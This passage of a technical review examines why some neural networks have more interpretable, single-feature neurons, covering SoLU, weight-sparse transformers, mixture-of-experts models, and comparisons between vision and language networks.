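The researchers spent one to two minutes on each of 660 neurons without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons from each kind of model, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

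A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the two, so some of the improvement may come from the normalisation rather than competition between neurons.

### Where the shared features went

Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models still had many shared features. One sign came from a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand of its activations, some from before the LayerNorm and some from after it. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the difference was striking.

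In a later note on the paper, the researchers said they had become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. They had hoped that neurons with clean strong activations would usually be clean overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least for designs like SoLU that aim to make strong activations clean. The rise to 60% therefore shows that more neurons had one clear theme at their strongest activations, but it doesn't show that more neurons served only one feature.

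The experiment still shows that changing the nonlinear gate, which turns a neuron's inputs into its activation, was enough to change how many neurons looked clean. Both kinds of model had the same training data, so the features occurred equally often and were about equally useful for prediction.

The restored performance is weaker evidence that models need features to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues call it circumstantial, and LayerNorm might also have helped by making training easier. Stronger competition between neurons also doesn't guarantee that each one represents a single feature, since Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron could be active at a time.

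### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

This discourages spreading a feature across neurons, because doing so uses more connections. Three later units need 15 connections to read a feature from five neurons, but only three to read it from one. Sparse weights also make the coordinates of the residual stream special, since rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into nonzero weights. Sparsity therefore favors lining features up with an axis, even where no activation function acts. This does not apply to ordinary transformers, where most weights are nonzero.

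The models learned to write Python. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task on its own. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model with the same training loss.

In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needed only nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer produced two signals, one that marked the opening quotation mark and one that was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the string.

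But small circuits can include shared neurons, as the agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore examined how the units behaved across all the training text, and found that some but not all were exactly monosemantic. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. The researchers did not report what share of neurons was monosemantic in either kind of model.

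A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This makes the connections easier to interpret, but it does not measure how many neurons are dedicated to single features.

### How much capability does weight sparsity cost?

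Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. This figure overstates the value of sharing, because some of the extra computation has other causes. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. Many neurons also stopped working during training.

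Varying sparsity and size separately is more informative. When Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser without changing the model's size, the circuits became smaller but the loss rose. When they widened the model and kept the number of *nonzero* weights fixed, the circuits became smaller and the loss fell. The wider model had more neurons and fewer connections per neuron, so this result fits the idea that a shortage of neurons contributes to sharing.

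Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why some sharing remained. Their models may still have had too few neurons, since their layers had thousands of units, while sparse autoencoders often have millions. Or it may be useful for a few neurons to share a small number of features, however wide the layer is.

### More neurons for the same computation

In the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, but every added neuron had to be computed for every input. Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of this computation because a router picks a few experts for each token and only those run.

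In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition. Suppose a neuron responds to ten unrelated features, each present on 1% of tokens, so it fires on nearly 10% of tokens. An ordinary layer computes every neuron on every token, so replacing this neuron with ten dedicated ones would take ten times as much computation. If only active neurons had to be computed, the ten would take about as much computation in total as the shared neuron, without the interference. Real mixture-of-experts models save only part of this computation because they switch neurons on and off in large blocks.

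*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* tests the prediction in toy models with 100 equally important features. A dense model had 20 hidden dimensions, while the others divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The models with more experts represented fewer features per dimension. The dense model had the lowest loss at every sparsity level, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

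All the models had the same total number of dimensions, so the experiment doesn't test whether extra capacity reduces sharing. The paper reports that the dense model represented more features than it had dimensions, while the mixture models represented only about as many features as dimensions. The mixture models may therefore have shared less because they dropped features, not because more features got their own dimension, let alone their own neuron.

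### Are expert neurons cleaner in language models?

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared six mixture-of-experts language models with six dense ones, using sparse probes trained to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech, digits, code comments and LaTeX fractions. A single neuron often detected a concept about as well as many neurons together in the mixture models, but usually did noticeably worse in the dense ones.

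One of the mixture models, OLMoE-1B-7B, uses 8,192 neurons in each layer for each token, the same number as the dense OLMo-1B. But it selects them from 65,536, so it has eight times as many neurons for about the same MLP computation. OLMoE also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that sparse routing matters more than the total number of parameters. However, OLMoE has about three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, so its advantage could come from either the routing or the extra neurons.

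The design of the test may also favour the mixture models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, then tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 95% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a probe that labels every token as containing it gets an F1 score of 0.97, regardless of the neurons' activations. Unless the researchers balanced the samples again after routing, some of the high scores could reflect the routing rather than the neurons.

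They also reported the best result for each concept, chosen from 32 layers in OLMo-7B but from 1,024 experts in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. With 5,000 tokens per concept, an average Qwen expert would receive only about 310, with about 80 of those used for testing. The best of thousands of scores on such small samples will tend to be too high.

Herbst and colleagues found that neurons were cleaner in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, had lower scores than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. But with sparser routing, each expert also processes fewer tokens and a narrower range of text, so both problems with the test would produce the same trend.

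Routing could still plausibly produce cleaner neurons. If the router sends German and French text to different experts, features of the two languages don't compete for the same neurons, whereas in a dense layer they would. The router then separates some of the inputs that a neuron's own gate would otherwise have to separate.

### Which features become clean?

Most of these language-model studies measured how many neurons or circuits became easier to interpret. None measured whether the features that gained dedicated neurons were more important or more frequent than those that kept sharing neurons. The best evidence about which features benefit comes from toy models.

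*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* divides 20 features among four experts with five dimensions each. When the researchers set up the router so that the first expert started with the five most important features, that expert represented four of them cleanly, while the other experts represented none of theirs cleanly. When they assigned the features at random, each expert cleanly represented only the most important feature or features it had started with.

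Importance therefore mattered, but mainly relative to the other features in the same expert. The eighth most important feature overall could get a dimension to itself if no more important feature had started in its expert, while the second most important might share one because it started in the same expert as the first. Features were active on 90% of inputs in these experiments, so those sharing a dimension would often interfere with each other even in a model without experts. All features were equally frequent, so the experiments don't test whether frequency matters.

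There are hints from language models that rare features can benefit too. Elhage and colleagues found SoLU neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a late neuron that helps spell out "nappies" by promoting "app" after "n". They had made little progress interpreting early-layer neurons in ordinary models, so many of the neurons that became readable with SoLU may represent specific words or phrases. But they found these examples by exploring the SoLU models, and didn't systematically search for the same neurons in ordinary ones.

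There is similar suggestive evidence from mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B that responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts, but the expert contains 768 neurons, and it may be that none of them is dedicated to those names. The concepts in their probing test were mostly broad and common. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested much rarer two-word phrases, and single neurons matched about a fifth of them in a mixture-of-experts Gemma model but almost none in a dense one.

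To find out which features benefit, researchers could train two models on the same data with only one difference, such as the activation function. They could then take a fixed list of features with known frequencies and check which ones have a clean neuron in each model, testing each neuron across its whole activation range. Comparing features of similar frequency but different effects on the loss would separate importance from frequency. In a mixture-of-experts model, the test would also have to include text that the router sends to other experts, because a neuron could otherwise look selective only because the router had filtered its inputs.

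## Why do convolutional vision networks have more interpretable neurons than language models?

Researchers found interpretable neurons in image classifiers years before they found them in transformers, and seemingly far more of them. Elhage and colleagues write that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 clearly correspond to features, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. If the difference is real, it may help show which of the proposed reasons matter. However, most of the vision evidence comes from networks designed between 2012 and 2015, and researchers judged those neurons by different tests.

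A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map with one activation per position. Researchers usually treat the whole map as one neuron, because the same weights produce every value in it.

### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they compared the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5% with the regions showing each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered. A neuron counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04.

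"Network Dissection" tested whether concepts line up with individual neurons by randomly rotating the outputs of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. Since a rotation loses no information, the concepts must line up with single neurons much more than with arbitrary directions.

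This contradicted a 2013 result from Szegedy and colleagues, cited in Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. The results may differ because Szegedy and colleagues looked for themes among top examples, while Bau and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts. Almost any direction can show a theme among its top examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues later found in BERT. In a similar comparison, universal neurons in language models match across random seeds better than mixtures of neurons do, so individual neurons are special directions in language models too.

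A detector in this sense can still be polysemantic. If a concept and a neuron's strongest activations each cover 0.5% of the image area, a score of 0.04 requires only 7.7% of those activations to fall on the concept. That is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but over 90% of the neuron's strongest activations can still fall on other things. Bau and colleagues also kept only the best label for each neuron, so a neuron that detected two concepts counted the same as a neuron that detected one.

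Human judgements give a better idea of the gap. For 194 of the 256 AlexNet neurons (76%), raters agreed that an earlier researcher's description fitted most of the 15 image patches that activated the neuron most strongly. Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU with ordinary language models and found a single rule that explained the strongest activations for only about 35% of the ordinary models' neurons. But their test was harder, because they had to find the rule themselves, while the AlexNet raters only had to accept or reject a description.

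### Curves, dog heads and a mixed neuron

The most detailed studies of vision neurons concern InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe several kinds of interpretable neuron. Some detect curves, each at a particular orientation. Others respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A neuron in a later layer responds to dogs' heads seen from any angle.

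Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten curve neurons in one layer. They tested the neurons on artificial curves, varying the orientation, radius and colour. The neurons responded to curves in their preferred orientations whatever the colour, in some cases at 24 standard deviations above their average activation. For one neuron, Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. These images covered the neuron's whole range of activation, which avoids the main weakness of looking only at the images that activate it most.

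The neuron fired at about 11% of positions, mostly weakly. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, since visualisations revealed faint curves in many images that had seemed to contain none. They conclude that any second function must be rare. *Curve Circuits* (2021) adds evidence from the weights by showing that hand-built curve neurons responded to artificial curves much as the learned ones did.

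By comparison, 50% of firings fitted the explanation for the GPT-2 neurons that Huang and colleagues tested, and that explanation counted as poor. The two percentages measure different things, because only the 55% weights each case by its activation. Still, a language neuron with 45% of its activation unexplained might not have counted as clean without the extra tests that curves allow.

InceptionV1 also has neurons that clearly respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They generated images that activate it and showed that it responds to whiskers, fur and shiny metal, not to something that cats and cars have in common.

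### Features that have no neuron

InceptionV1's curve neurons don't cover every orientation equally. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers and found curve features at orientations where no neuron responded well. So some curve features share neurons, even though curve detectors are the best-known family of interpretable neurons.

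Gorton also studied a neuron that fires for curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew, which suggests that the neuron combines two features. Two such curves can rarely occupy the same position, so sharing a neuron should cause little interference. Importance and frequency don't obviously explain why these curves share a neuron while others do not, unless some orientations are more useful or more common in photographs.

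Other examples are less clear. The autoencoder split one neuron that prefers boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature. It had eight times as many units as the group of neurons it was trained on, so it could have produced that split even if the neuron represented one broad feature. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report based on examples, so it does not show what share of InceptionV1's neurons are mixed.

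Features also spread across the network's parallel branches, which use filters of different sizes. In the layer with the curve neurons, curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch with the largest filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features in superposition across layers too, which inspecting one neuron at a time would miss.

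### Is InceptionV1 typical?

Larger models have more neurons, so they could give more features their own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. They gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units.

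Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No model did better than GoogLeNet, although some had over ten times as many parameters or were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. Most differences between models were too small to be statistically significant, so the evidence that scale doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that modern networks are much less interpretable.

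The good scores also depended on using the images that activated each neuron most strongly. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with images from the 99th percentile of activation instead, accuracy fell sharply. Like language neurons, vision neurons therefore have clean strong activations and weaker ones that are hard to predict.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the human participants with a model that judges how similar images look, which let them score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The model's scores for single units had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Average scores for the vision models ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet, the source of much of what people believe about vision neurons, had the highest average. More accurate classifiers tended to have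 less interpretable units.

Neither version of the test can show that a neuron is dedicated to one feature, because the scores only measure how predictable its responses are from example images. The neuron for cats and cars would probably score well, since the nine images that activate it most would include both, and a participant could match a new picture of a car to the cars among them.

### Vision transformers

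A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them the way a language model processes tokens. Researchers can therefore use it to study visual features in an architecture close to a language model's.

Bağcı and colleagues applied their splitting method to DINOv2, a vision transformer. They measured how similar the images that most strongly activate a unit are to one another, and this score rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. Splitting any varied group of images into clusters would raise such a score, so their other test is more convincing. It measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all the images, and that score rose from 10.5 to 34.1. The network's classification accuracy stayed the same, as the method guarantees.

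In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) searched the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, for units that respond to several properties. They used 500 artificial images of coloured shapes to pick out the most selective units, and many of these still responded to several properties. One preferred circles, squares and the colour pink. With so few images and only 16 properties, the study can't show what these units do in photographs.

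Both studies examined the *outputs* of MLP layers, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the hidden neurons. No activation function acts on those output coordinates, so the nonlinear-gate explanation gives little reason to expect them to be interpretable. The hidden neurons of the same models could be much more interpretable.

Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits in language models when they used hidden neurons instead of MLP outputs. Language neurons also look easier to interpret when researchers judge only their strongest activations. Geva and colleagues (2020) had found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The gap between vision and language is probably smaller than it once seemed, but no single measure has yet shown how large it is.

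### What could make vision different?

Edges appear in almost every photograph, and simple visual patterns vary in only a few ways, such as orientation, size and colour. Language includes a great many names, phrases and facts that each appear rarely. According to the frequency explanation, it should therefore be easier for a network to give early visual features their own neurons.

Differences between layers support the idea that rarer features are more likely to share neurons. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as features become more specific and rarer. Floppy ears, for example, are much less common than edges. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that layer must distinguish many rare combinations of words. If depth itself were the cause, both kinds of model should show the same pattern across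 layers. GPT-2's early layers also contain many universal neurons for single tokens, which is consistent with the role of rarity because a token is at least as common as any phrase that contains it.

Frequency alone isn't enough to explain dedicated neurons. In the two-feature example, equally important features share a dimension whenever each is active less than about 57% of the time. A curve neuron fires at only 11% of positions, and clear curves are even rarer. Early visual features would need to be not only common but also few enough for the layer to have room for them.

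Bau and colleagues have some evidence that the number of neurons in a layer affects how many concepts get a detector. When they tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, it detected many more concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. The network may already have had detectors for all the concepts that help it classify scenes, which would leave some neurons spare. They also suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts. A third possibility is that the new neurons detected things that were missing from the list of 1,197 concepts.

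The layer with the curve neurons applies each filter at every position in a 28 by 28 grid, or 784 times per image. An error in the filter would do harm wherever the feature appears, which makes the feature more important to the loss.

Neuron reuse is a poor explanation for the difference, because transformers reuse their neurons too. An MLP neuron applies the same weights to every token, so it runs 1,000 times on a passage of 1,000 tokens. Reuse might help explain why both kinds of network have interpretable neurons, but not why convolutional networks have more.

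In InceptionV1, a ReLU follows every convolution and no residual stream carries features past it, so even a feature that a layer only passes along has to go through the layer's neurons. In a transformer, such features can stay in the residual stream, where individual axes have little special significance, and only the features that an MLP layer computes have to go through its neurons.

ConvNeXt fits this account. It is convolutional, but like a transformer it has a residual stream with no activation function on the running sum. Participants found its units harder to predict than GoogLeNet's. ResNet also has a residual stream, but it applies a ReLU after each addition. In *Network Dissection*, ResNet had more distinct detectors than VGG, GoogLeNet or AlexNet, although its last layer also has many more neurons than AlexNet's. These networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only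 suggestive.

Training methods may also matter. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes the axes easier to rotate during training. It is unclear why it would, since it acts on each neuron separately and leaves the ReLU in place. The original InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, which could be one reason its neurons are unusually interpretable.

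**Images are easier to judge than text.** A person can quickly see that an imperfect curve resembles a curve, but what two pieces of text have in common may depend on grammar or on words much earlier in the passage. Researchers can also adjust an image's pixels gradually until a neuron fires as strongly as possible, or draw curves at any angle to test it. Text has no equally simple equivalent because tokens are discrete.

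If this were the whole explanation, people would recognise dedicated neurons more often in vision networks, but those networks would not have more of them. It cannot explain why rotating AlexNet's neurons removed most of the detectors, because the scoring was automatic. However, that test did not compare vision with language.

### Separating architecture from data

The cleanest experiment would be to train two architectures, such as a convolutional network with a ReLU after every layer and an ordinary transformer, once on images and once on text. If common features are the reason, both networks should have more dedicated neurons when trained on images. If the ReLU after every layer is the reason, the convolutional network should have more than the transformer on either kind of data.

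The task would have to be the same too. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories may need far fewer features than predicting which of 50,000 tokens comes next. Researchers could instead convert image patches into a fixed vocabulary of codes and train the networks to predict the next code, with the same number of neurons and possible answers as the language models.

A comparison of vision and language models would also need a measure that doesn't depend on how easily people interpret the examples. One option is the excess correlation that Gurnee and colleagues used to match neurons between models trained from different random seeds. It can't prove that a neuron is dedicated, but it works the same way for images and text.

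Existing studies cover parts of this design. Zimmermann and colleagues compared many architectures, but only on images. Zhou and Klindt used the same measure on vision and language models, but the models differed in more than their data, and the language models saw only isolated words. Bau and colleagues kept the AlexNet architecture and changed the training, again only with visual input. A version trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Training on scenes produced more distinct detectors than training on objects, though this may be partly because many labels in the list of concepts came from pictures of scenes. The data and task can therefore change which neurons emerge even when the architecture stays the same.
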